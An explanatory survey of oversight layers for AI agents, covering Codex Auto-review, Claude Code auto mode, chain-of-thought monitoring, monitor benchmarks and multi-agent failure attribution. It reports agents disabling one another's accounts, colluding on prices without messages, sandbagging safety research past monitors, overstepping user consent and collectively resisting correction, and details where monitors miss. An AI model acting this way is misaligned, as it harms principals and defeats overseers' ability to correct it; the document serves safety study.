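# Oversight layers for deployed AI agents: detecting and correcting unintended behaviour when many agents interact

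## What an oversight layer is and what changes when agents interact

An oversight layer is a system outside an AI agent that monitors what the agent does and lets a person or another system step in. An agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and spending money. Companies now leave agents to work for hours at a time, often alongside other agents, some of which belong to someone else. The oversight layers that OpenAI and Anthropic have built into their coding products judge one agent's actions at a time. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough when agents affect one another.

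### How agents work and how they meet

An agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes three repeating steps: the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. The loop makes an agent more than a chatbot, because an agent repairing a program can try one fix, see it fail and try another without a new instruction. It also means that whoever approves the task approves actions that nobody has listed yet.

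An agent encounters other agents through the observing step. Reid and colleagues call a system multi-agent if two or more agents in it can affect what each other does or knows. Delegation is the simplest case, and coding products already start worker agents that take sub-tasks in parallel and report back. Agents can also exchange messages as equals. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with a defined input and output, but have difficulty when the other is a long-lived peer with its own goal.

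Agents can also interact without communicating directly. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues found few organisations that connect agents on purpose, but two employees' assistants may still interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase. Agents can also affect each other through a shared budget or a market. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs.

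### The two parts of the layer

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of an oversight layer. It treats the layer as one part of a wider agent infrastructure that also includes identity schemes for agents and ways to undo their actions. The layer consists of a monitoring system that detects when an agent's work needs outside intervention and an interface that lets an actor, or overseer, intervene. The overseer may refuse an action or only supply a missing fact, such as what the agent has no authority to do. The overseer might be the agent's user, a manager whose staff use agents, or a trusted automated system. An automated overseer becomes attractive when the monitor raises more flags than people can read.

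Chan and colleagues propose four functions for an oversight layer. It can reject unsafe actions, such as an agent's attempt to empty its user's bank account after reading hidden instructions on a web page. It can make agents more useful by asking a person for help when an agent is stuck, so that nobody has to restart the task. It can support accountability by recording that a user explicitly approved an action that later harmed someone. It can also show which agents' actions overseers often reject, which an insurer could use to set terms.

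Much of this is already done elsewhere. Banks freeze accounts after unusual activity, card companies look for payments the cardholder may not have intended, and online services ask for confirmation when someone logs in from a new device. Companies use endpoint detection tools to monitor their computers for suspicious behaviour. Chan and colleagues suggest building on these systems. The comparison works well for a single agent but less well for several, because a basic fraud check assesses one account on behalf of one owner, and a group of agents may have neither a single account nor a single owner.

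### One action, from request to record

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows how the parts fit together. It works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it may read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. If it tries to fetch something from the internet, the sandbox blocks the request. Until 2026, Codex then had to wait for its user's permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, a separate agent that grades the request against the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewing agent returns a decision with a rationale. The action runs if the reviewer approves it; otherwise, Codex receives an instruction to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask the user.

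Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the proportions with a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went unreviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent continued in a safer way. The other three reached a person.

Any oversight layer has to settle the same points along the way:

- Recording comes first, since a monitor can judge only what the trace contains. The trace is the record of an agent's inputs, reasoning, messages and actions. For OpenAI's monitoring of its own internal coding agents, IT Brief UK reported that it includes the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.
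- The monitor then examines the behaviour, and a threshold determines how suspicious something must look before it counts as a flag. Codex in effect has two thresholds, because the sandbox boundary settles what gets a review at all.
- Escalation rules determine who receives a flag. In Anthropic's Claude Code, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains, an automated classifier checks each action, and three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, hand approval back to the user.
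- Intervention has to come in time. If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes, the exchange is notification and not control.
- The record of the decision comes last. Without it, nobody can later establish who approved what, or notice that one agent keeps drawing refusals.

Two numbers describe how well the monitor works: recall, the share of real problems it flags, and the false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging generally raises both, so neither number is very informative alone.

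Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. Trębacz and colleagues also ran it on real requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. That suggests a false alarm rate of about 0.9% if the users were always right to approve, which there is reason to doubt. When Anthropic swapped a dangerous command into the permission prompts of 1,053 paid testers, the testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

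Because harmful actions are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be false even when its recall is high and its false alarm rate is low. Suppose ten actions in 10,000 are harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches nine of the ten harmful actions but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so about eleven in every twelve flags are false.

Both measures also assume that each individual action or session either is or is not a problem. This assumption can fail for groups of agents.

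### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The usual vocabulary for group failures comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report. The report classifies these failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a clear objective but fail to align their behaviour to achieve it. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Those were older models, and Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to prevent much of this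 kind of failure. It still happens, though. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on building a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name.

Conflict here is broader than its everyday meaning. It covers any case where agents with different but partly overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Economists say such an outcome is off the Pareto frontier. Wars, lawsuits and overfishing all qualify, as does the flooded job queue. In a harsher case, an experiment by Anthropic, three agents were instructed to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none was told about the others. Although their instructions included nothing harmful, the agents disabled one another's accounts and shut down one another's processes.

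Collusion is cooperation that ought not to happen, typically in secret and at a third party's expense. In Anthropic's pricing game, competing sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When every direct channel was removed, they still matched prices to the penny through the public listings, so there was no incriminating message for a monitor to find. Hammond and colleagues warn that more capable models may make conflict and collusion worse, since in both cases the agents' objectives work against the outcome people want.

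All of this makes "unintended behaviour" hard to define. Behaviour is unintended relative to the wishes of some principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and different principals want different things. The sellers behind the pricing agents asked for profit and got it, but the buyers would not have wanted that outcome. Hammond and colleagues stress that aligning every agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict between principals whose interests diverge. Whoever builds an oversight layer for a group of agents therefore has to choose whose wishes it will enforce, which is rarely necessary when one user watches one agent.

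### Four purchases and one budget

Suppose a company has four purchasing agents that share a budget of $25,000. Each agent may spend up to $10,000, and each spends $9,000. Every purchase passes its own check, but the total is $36,000, which is $11,000 over budget.

A monitor that checks purchases one at a time would have had nothing to flag, even with perfect recall, because no purchase broke the rule it enforces. Which purchase was at fault depends on timing. If the orders went through in sequence, it was the third, which took the total from $18,000 to $27,000. If all four went through at once, no single purchase was at fault. The type of failure also depends on facts that the ledger doesn't record. It is miscoordination if one purchasing manager is behind all four agents, and closer to conflict if four departments are competing for the money.

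*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves more generally that whenever two or more agents draw on one budget and each checks only its own spending, two of them can make purchases that are each valid from the same starting state but together exceed the total. The company could prevent this by splitting the budget into four quotas of $6,250, but that would block a $9,000 purchase even if the other three agents bought nothing. It could instead keep one authoritative ledger that checks the total before each order goes through, which would block the third order.

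Agents can exceed a shared limit even when they are shown the running total, though showing it seems simpler than enforcing the limit in software. Heng tested this with a team of three agents that shared a limit of 20 commands. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs without a live count, and in four out of five with one. It never exceeded the limit when the software kept the count and refused the twenty-first command. Five runs of a single task are too few to give precise rates, but they are enough to show that agents can see the correct count and still exceed the limit.

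The same problem can arise with constraints other than budgets. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) constructs a lending case with two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. One group has thinner credit files, so its risk estimates are less certain. Every component passes its local check on every decision, but the system as a whole still violates a constraint on collective outcomes.

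### Where oversight should sit

There are four broad views on what this arithmetic means for the design of oversight. The first is that oversight belongs on each agent, with a monitor close enough to its reasoning and actions to stop a bad step before it happens, much as Auto-review does. The second would monitor the group, since, as Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. The third would build oversight into the systems that agents share, which Chan and colleagues compare to traffic lights rather than driver training. The fourth relies mainly on human reviewers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes human oversight as a deliberate layer around the task, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively. However, *AI Agents Under EU Law*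 (2026) notes that in a chain of delegating agents, no human sees the intermediate outputs.

These views differ on four questions of fact. The first is whether agents that behave well alone also behave well together. If they do, checking each of them may be enough. The second is whether failures come from missing warnings or from not acting on them. If the problem is not acting, better monitors will change little. The third is whether intervening on single agents can stop a group. Anderson cites a result that agents which each accept correction can collectively resist it. The fourth is whether anyone is in a position to intervene. Reid and colleagues show how an organisation's reach shrinks once its agents deal with agents that it does not govern.

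## The case for monitoring each agent's reasoning and actions

Each action a group of agents takes, such as sending a payment or message or deleting a file, starts as one agent's tool call, and any plan behind it probably passed through that agent's chain of thought. Supporters of oversight on each agent conclude that a monitor reading every agent's reasoning and actions can catch trouble where it starts, before it reaches anyone else. For example, when the three agents rewriting the same program disabled one another's accounts, each shutdown was a command from one agent, and a reviewer could have refused it without understanding the wider conflict. The default rules for such a reviewer in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* include a ban on modifying shared resources or jobs that the agent did not create.

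Interactions between agents usually leave a record too. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists four things an overseer can examine: messages between agents, a model's internal activations, its chain of thought and its external actions. Today's agents write to one another in text, so a monitor assigned to one agent can read what that agent sends and receives.

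Companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models to monitor other models during training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes such monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally. Improving these monitors does not require an agreement between companies or a new shared system.

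UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well one can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. On this definition, monitorability is a property of the agent and the record it leaves, so a monitor that works well on one model may do worse on the next, even if nobody changes the monitor.

### Review before an action

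Fixed rules determine which of Codex's actions go to Auto-review. The triggers in OpenAI's documentation include shell commands that request permissions beyond the sandbox, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, calls to connected apps that require approval, and a first visit to a new website. Switching to Auto-review does not itself expand what Codex is allowed to do.

Trębacz and colleagues argue for using a separate agent as the reviewer because training pushes the main agent to complete the user's task, so it may treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer has a narrower job. The software ends the run after repeated refusals to discourage Codex from trying to game the reviewer.

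Anthropic's equivalent for Claude Code, called auto mode, sorts actions in stages:

1. Fixed rules let through tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with narrow commands that the user has already allowed.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go through, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, a model that answers only yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking.
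4. If the filter flags an action, the model examines the same record again and reasons before it decides.
5. A blocked action returns to the agent with an explanation. If the blocks reach the limit and no user is present to take over, the process ends.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewing model to make a bad decision. It also tested a version that included the explanations and tool results, which performed worse on overeager actions. A version that received only the commands had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

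Adding the second look reduces interruptions but causes more problems to be missed. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the false alarm rate was 8.5% with the fast filter alone and 0.4% with the full system. On 52 real overeager actions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. That 17% is about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, but those are a different kind of problem, so the gap does not show that real cases are harder in general.

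In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user might ask an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the code's shared history, which the request didn't cover. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

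Outside tests give a wide range of results. In one that Anthropic commissioned on hidden instructions in web pages and files, Auto-review cut the rate of successful attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models running auto mode, but Claude's average was only 0.09% without a reviewer, so the difference between companies mostly reflects the underlying models. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reported an 81% miss rate for auto mode across 128 scenarios in managing software systems, though these were deliberately ambiguous and the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. A more general problem in the same test was that many risky changes were file edits, which the reviewing model never received. Auto-review has the same gap. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may do harm inside the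 sandbox without triggering a review.

Claude Code also runs checks when one agent delegates to another. Inside the worker agent, the coordinating agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so every task looks authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the task at delegation, when it can still distinguish the agent's instruction from a user's, and may reject it. When the worker finishes, the reviewer checks its full action history in case something the worker read misled it, but can then only attach a warning to the results. This is the most direct way that oversight of individual agents addresses their interactions, and it depends on the same software running both agents.

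### Reading the chain of thought

Some problems can't be detected from a single command. An agent might delete a test file because it judged the file obsolete, or to make a failing program pass, and only its reasoning might show which. In a second design, the monitor therefore reads reasoning and actions together over a long stretch of work, as OpenAI does when it monitors its internal coding agents.

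The monitor receives the trace and instructions on what to look for. UK AISI's primer lists mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. The monitor returns a verdict or a score for how suspicious the behaviour looks. A score above the threshold triggers an automatic safeguard or sends the case to staff. OpenAI sets deadlines for staff handling these cases. A monitor that reads the session only after it ends can limit the damage but cannot prevent the action.

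There is good evidence that access to an agent's reasoning helps monitors. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed those that read only actions, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor. It concluded that leading models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable. In one type of test, researchers give the model a harmless main task and a secret harmful one, determine from the outcome whether it completed the harmful task, and score the monitor on whether it reached the same answer. This method depends on knowing the outcome, and *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that researchers often have to infer it by rules of thumb, which introduces labelling errors.

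Expert opinion also supports monitoring both reasoning and actions. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and universities. In a summary, Taylor (2026) calls chain of thought the most informative signal now available, useful for detecting reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) and for noticing when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, which works where a harmful action is obviously incriminating.

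That qualification matters for groups. A $9,000 purchase within a $10,000 limit isn't incriminating. When the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game matched prices without exchanging messages, any record of why would have been in their reasoning. A per-agent monitor that reads this reasoning has at least some chance of catching coordination that looks like ordinary business from outside.

Anthropic presents the two designs as complementary because they cover different failures. A reviewer that never reads a model's reasoning can still block the resulting action when that reasoning conceals the model's purpose. If the action looks innocent, the reasoning may reveal the purpose.

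### AgentMonBench: judging long sessions

Many of the decisions an overseer would want to know about break no rule. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, asked Codex to choose a setting for a classifier without specifying whether accuracy or recall mattered more. Codex chose the setting that raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 and cut recall from 1.00 to 0.33. It explained the assumption behind this choice only afterwards, though many users would have wanted to be consulted first.

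AgentMonBench, the benchmark that Sun and colleagues built, tests whether a monitor can find such decisions in software work and point to the evidence. It has three parts, each with 100 examples:

- SpecGAP removes requirements from a task document, 484 in all, and leaves the finished code unchanged. The monitor has to identify important behaviour in the code that the document no longer specifies.
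- SilentSwap leaves the document intact and changes five behaviours in each codebase. The existing tests still pass, so the monitor has to notice that the code and the document disagree.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor receives only the record before the objection and has to name the decision that the user should have had a chance to confirm.

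Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first with the raw material and then with a graph that grouped related evidence. For session records, the graph links each user demand to the agent's actions and responses. Ordinary software builds the graph without calling a language model.

The scores run from 0 to 1. On SpecGAP, scores combining recall with the share of findings that were correct ranged from 0.123 to 0.494 with raw material, and the best score with the graph was 0.558. On SilentSwap, scores for explaining the changes correctly ranged from 0.125 to 0.690 with raw material, and the best score with the graph was 0.730. On FeedbackTrace, scores for agreement with the decision that human reviewers had confirmed ranged from 0.258 to 0.513 with raw material, and the best score with the graph was only slightly higher, at 0.518.

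Even these middling results came with help. The instructions told monitors that each SilentSwap codebase contained exactly five changes and that each FeedbackTrace session contained a decision worth raising. A deployed monitor has no such assurance. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on three models, mixing 50 examples that warranted telling the user with 50 that did not. On FeedbackTrace, the results were as follows:

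| Monitor | Material | Flagged when warranted | Flagged when not warranted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw record | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Graph | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Raw record | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | Graph | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw record | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | Graph | 54% | 16% |

Luna had a recall of 90%, but it flagged nearly every session, so a flag from it was little evidence that a session warranted one. With the graph, GLM-5.3 was more than three times as likely to flag a session that warranted it as one that did not, but it missed almost half of the sessions it should have flagged.

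Better access to the record would not solve most of this. Sun and colleagues traced the failures that remained even with the graph, and in every FeedbackTrace failure the monitor had access to the relevant events. Between 69% and 81% of the failures on the other two parts were also errors of judgement, made with the necessary evidence available. Anthropic's experience with consent was similar. Monitors seem better at finding the facts than at working out what a user would have wanted.

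Monitors did worse on longer sessions. On average, three monitors given raw records cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of FeedbackTrace sessions, but in only 42% of the longest third. This suggests that monitors may struggle with agents that work for hours.

AgentMonBench probably understates how well the best current monitors can handle plainly dangerous actions. Its targets are often matters of judgement, language models did much of the grading, and its eight models do not include OpenAI's newer GPT-6 series. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at recognising risk and at interpreting a user's intentions. But identifying unintended behaviour often requires similar judgement, so the benchmark is more relevant to it than a test built from obvious sabotage.

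### When the reasoning stops being informative

A chain of thought does not necessarily record what drove an action. *Do AI models want to be monitored?* observes that developers do not expressly train models to make their reasoning monitorable. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reported on research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed one of its models covertly underperforming on safety research.

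Models may become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how far it can control what it writes. A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read. Better basic training and some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and training on text produced by other models could both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that monitoring models through their reasoning will become harder as they scale.

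*Loss of Oversight* identified more than twenty ways in which current methods could degrade. Its experts disagreed about some of the most serious, including a change to models that reason entirely in their internal state, with no readable text. By December there was also evidence from UK AISI's pre-release tests of leading models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used these tests to track the properties that monitoring depends on, and found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

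Developers can train models to reason more informatively. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. This stage uses no labelled examples and no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a monitor. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less monitorable. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that nobody had degraded. These results are encouraging, but repairing known damage in a test model is easier than preserving monitorability throughout the training of a leading commercial model.

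Developers also have reasons to accept some loss of monitorability. According to the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers, might make models safer but make their reasoning less useful to a monitor. The brief leaves open which should take priority. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers at several laboratories, recommends that developers consider the effect on monitoring when making such decisions.

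Outsiders can hold developers to this only if they know what is changing. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* would have independent evaluators verify reports on "opaque serial depth", roughly how many computation steps a model can perform in sequence without producing anything readable. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models. Evaluators could rely on employee interviews and a whistleblower channel, so companies would not need to reveal their designs.

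If written reasoning does become uninformative, monitors could read a model's internal activations instead. Taylor reports that some companies have begun to use simple versions of this in their products, but more advanced techniques are not ready for safety-critical work. Monitors could also still check agents' actions, though the experts in *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether that would be enough to prevent harm.

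### What better monitoring costs

Trębacz and colleagues ran Auto-review on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, even though they had found that stronger models reviewed better. The reviewer runs before each risky action, and each review adds expense and delay. Checking every action in their snapshot, not only those that left the sandbox, would have required about fourteen times as many reviews.

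More computation improves monitoring. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that giving a weak monitor more computation for each case made it better at monitoring a strong agent, and that the improvement was larger when the monitor could see the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped. Replacing the agent with a smaller model that reasoned for longer kept the same level of ability and made monitoring easier, but the smaller model took more computation in total to run.

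The practical response has been to spend selectively, as auto mode does with its fixed rules, quick filter and slower second look. This keeps costs down, but some actions get little or no scrutiny. Charging users for the reviewer also gives them a reason to turn it off. On OpenAI's forum, a user started the thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high* to ask whether the reviewer counted against paid usage and how to disable it. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging subscribers to most of its Claude Code plans for the reviewer's extra tokens. False alarms also take up staff time, which does not fall as computing gets cheaper.

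### Shared blind spots

Developers often build monitors from their own models. A Codex agent reviews Codex, and Anthropic's early version of auto mode used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review Claude. A separate reviewer helps when the agent is too eager to finish its task, but helps less when the agent has misunderstood something, because a related model may misunderstand it in the same way.

A second check is more useful the less its errors overlap with those of the first. If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful actions will get past both. If they miss the same actions, 10% will still get through.

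Errors can overlap even between very different reviewers. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer let through 116 dangerous commands and blocked 937. Human testers caught six of the commands it let through (about 5%) and 137 of those it blocked (about 15%). Some commands were apparently harder for both people and the model to catch. Errors may well overlap more between two models from the same developer, though the study didn't test that.

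One remedy is to give reviewers different information. Auto mode's reviewer never receives the agent's explanation, so it cannot pick up errors from that explanation. A developer could also use another company's model as the reviewer, but would have to send that company its traces.

Outside testing can reveal weaknesses that a developer has overlooked. The safety organisation Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared with Anthropic some of those that auto mode missed. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context about the systems it protects, its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The miss rate also fell on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. But such figures depend heavily on the choice of test cases. In UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), a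 single monitor's miss rate on successful attacks ranged from 0.2% to 23%.

Even a good monitor is useless on agents it does not cover. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the affected evaluations, according to *Do AI models want to be monitored?*, although OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the behaviour. UK AISI added real-time monitoring to its own tests only after agents in one of them had acted against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and check whether monitors cover every internal use, whether they would detect a rogue agent, and whether the monitors themselves can be trusted. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

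## The case for monitoring the group

Even a monitor on every purchasing agent would have missed the $11,000 overspend, because no single agent's trace contains the total. *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's description of research it wants to fund, calls collusion, cascading failures and emergent collective capabilities "fundamentally population-level phenomena". In a cascading failure, one agent's error enters another's work and spreads from there. A collective capability is something a group can do but no member can do alone. The evidence for all three lies in how the agents' actions relate to one another, so a monitor has to examine several agents together.

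*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) describes an experiment by Makins and colleagues that supports monitoring the group. An attack divided among several copies of a model got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

### Adding up the purchases

A very simple group-level check is enough to detect the overspend. A monitor collects all four agents' purchase records, matches them to the shared budget and keeps a running total. If the orders arrive in sequence, it flags the third. It could also warn after the second order, when only $7,000 remains. That is less than the $10,000 that any agent may spend, so the next order could break the budget. If all four orders go through at once, the monitor can only report the overspend afterwards, and someone has to cancel orders.

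This check works because somebody knew the rule in advance and could express it as a sum. Many group failures can't be caught with such a formula. Researchers have developed methods for some harder tasks: finding the step that caused a failure, testing whether agents coordinate, detecting secret collusion, and tracking whether shared work is getting done.

### Finding the step that went wrong

To investigate a failure, an overseer first needs a joined trace, a single record that puts every agent's messages and actions in order and shows who passed what to whom. Failure attribution means searching that record for the agent and step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the target of this search as the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

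Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer real-world questions, and three experts labelled the decisive errors. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then tested three ways of having a language model find the errors: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent responsible and only 14.2% for naming the step.

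Naming the agent at fault is easier than identifying the faulty step, partly because each agent may act many times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

Finding the step that caused a failure is hard because the failure often becomes visible long after that step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a web agent retrieved a table of films at step 12. At step 16 an assistant made the decisive error by leaving out one film when it used the table to compare two rankings. At step 19 the system answered five instead of six.

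Newer methods reconstruct such paths before assigning blame. DeFA links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used, marks suspicious steps and traces how later steps used them. A model then chooses the decisive error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also looks for loops, in which agents keep acting without making progress. Its method keeps at most four candidate errors and has a model judge whether fixing each one would have saved the run. Its step accuracy was 3.45 percentage points above the best earlier result on failures of a hand-built system and 4.40 points above it on failures of automatically generated systems.

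Deng and colleagues tested DeFA on the collection of 184 failures, called Who&When, and on part of a newer one, Who&When Pro. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the same model, GLM-5.2, ran each method:

| Method | Who&When, agent | Who&When, step | Pro, agent | Pro, step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole log at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Repeated halving | 54.9 | 31.5 | 60.7 | 64.3 |
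| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 85.4 | 80.3 |

Using a newer model was clearly not enough, since GLM-5.2 found only 17.9% of the original steps when it read the whole log at once. The high scores on Pro are harder to interpret. According to *ReCast* (2026), Pro's builders took successful runs, inserted an error into each and kept those that then failed. This makes the labels reliable, but a planted error is probably easier to spot than one of several natural mistakes, and even the simplest method found 69.7% of the planted errors. The 52.7% score is the better guide to real failures, and at that rate investigators would still start from the wrong step almost half the time.

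Attributing a failure requires a complete joined trace and a capable model but no access to the agents' internals, so an organisation that runs all the agents can do it. The diagnoses can also help prevent later failures. When Deng and colleagues fed them into a system that turns past runs into reusable instructions, accuracy on test tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points.

However, attribution starts only once somebody knows that a task has failed, and its aim is to find one culprit. This suits the film count better than the purchases, where cancelling any one of the four orders would still leave a total of $27,000. If the orders came in sequence, Zhang and colleagues' definition would allow an investigator to blame the third agent and assume that the fourth would then have held back. If they all came at once, the definition does not apply, because it assumes that agents take turns.

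### Testing for coordination

Before anything has failed, an overseer may want to know whether agents are coordinating. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) introduces statistical tests for this that use only a record of what each agent did and when, without needing any messages.

The tests use mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is enough to settle a fair coin toss. Riedl takes the current actions of two agents, A and B, and splits the information they give about what happens next into four parts:

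total = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent, while synergistic information is available only from both together. Suppose that each agent chooses high or low with equal probability, and an observer wants to predict whether the group's next total will rise:

| What makes the total rise | Bits from A alone | Bits from B alone | Bits from both | Kind of information |
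| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B, choosing independently, make different choices | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |
| A and B, which always choose alike, both choose high | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| A chooses high, whatever B does independently | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to A |

Two copies of one model that always make the same choices produce redundancy, even if neither responds to the other. Synergy appears when the outcome depends on how the agents' choices combine.

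In Riedl's main experiments, ten agents each guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of the group or one another's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten reacted to "too low" in the same way, the total could overshoot, so they did better by taking different roles. Riedl calculated each pair's synergy in predicting its own next guesses, and used the median across all pairs as the group's score.

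To rule out chance, Riedl compared the real record with shuffled versions. One shuffle mixes up which agent made which guess, which destroys any stable division of roles. Another shifts the agents' guesses in time, which preserves each agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others. If the real record scores no higher than the shuffled ones, the test provides no evidence of that kind of coordination.

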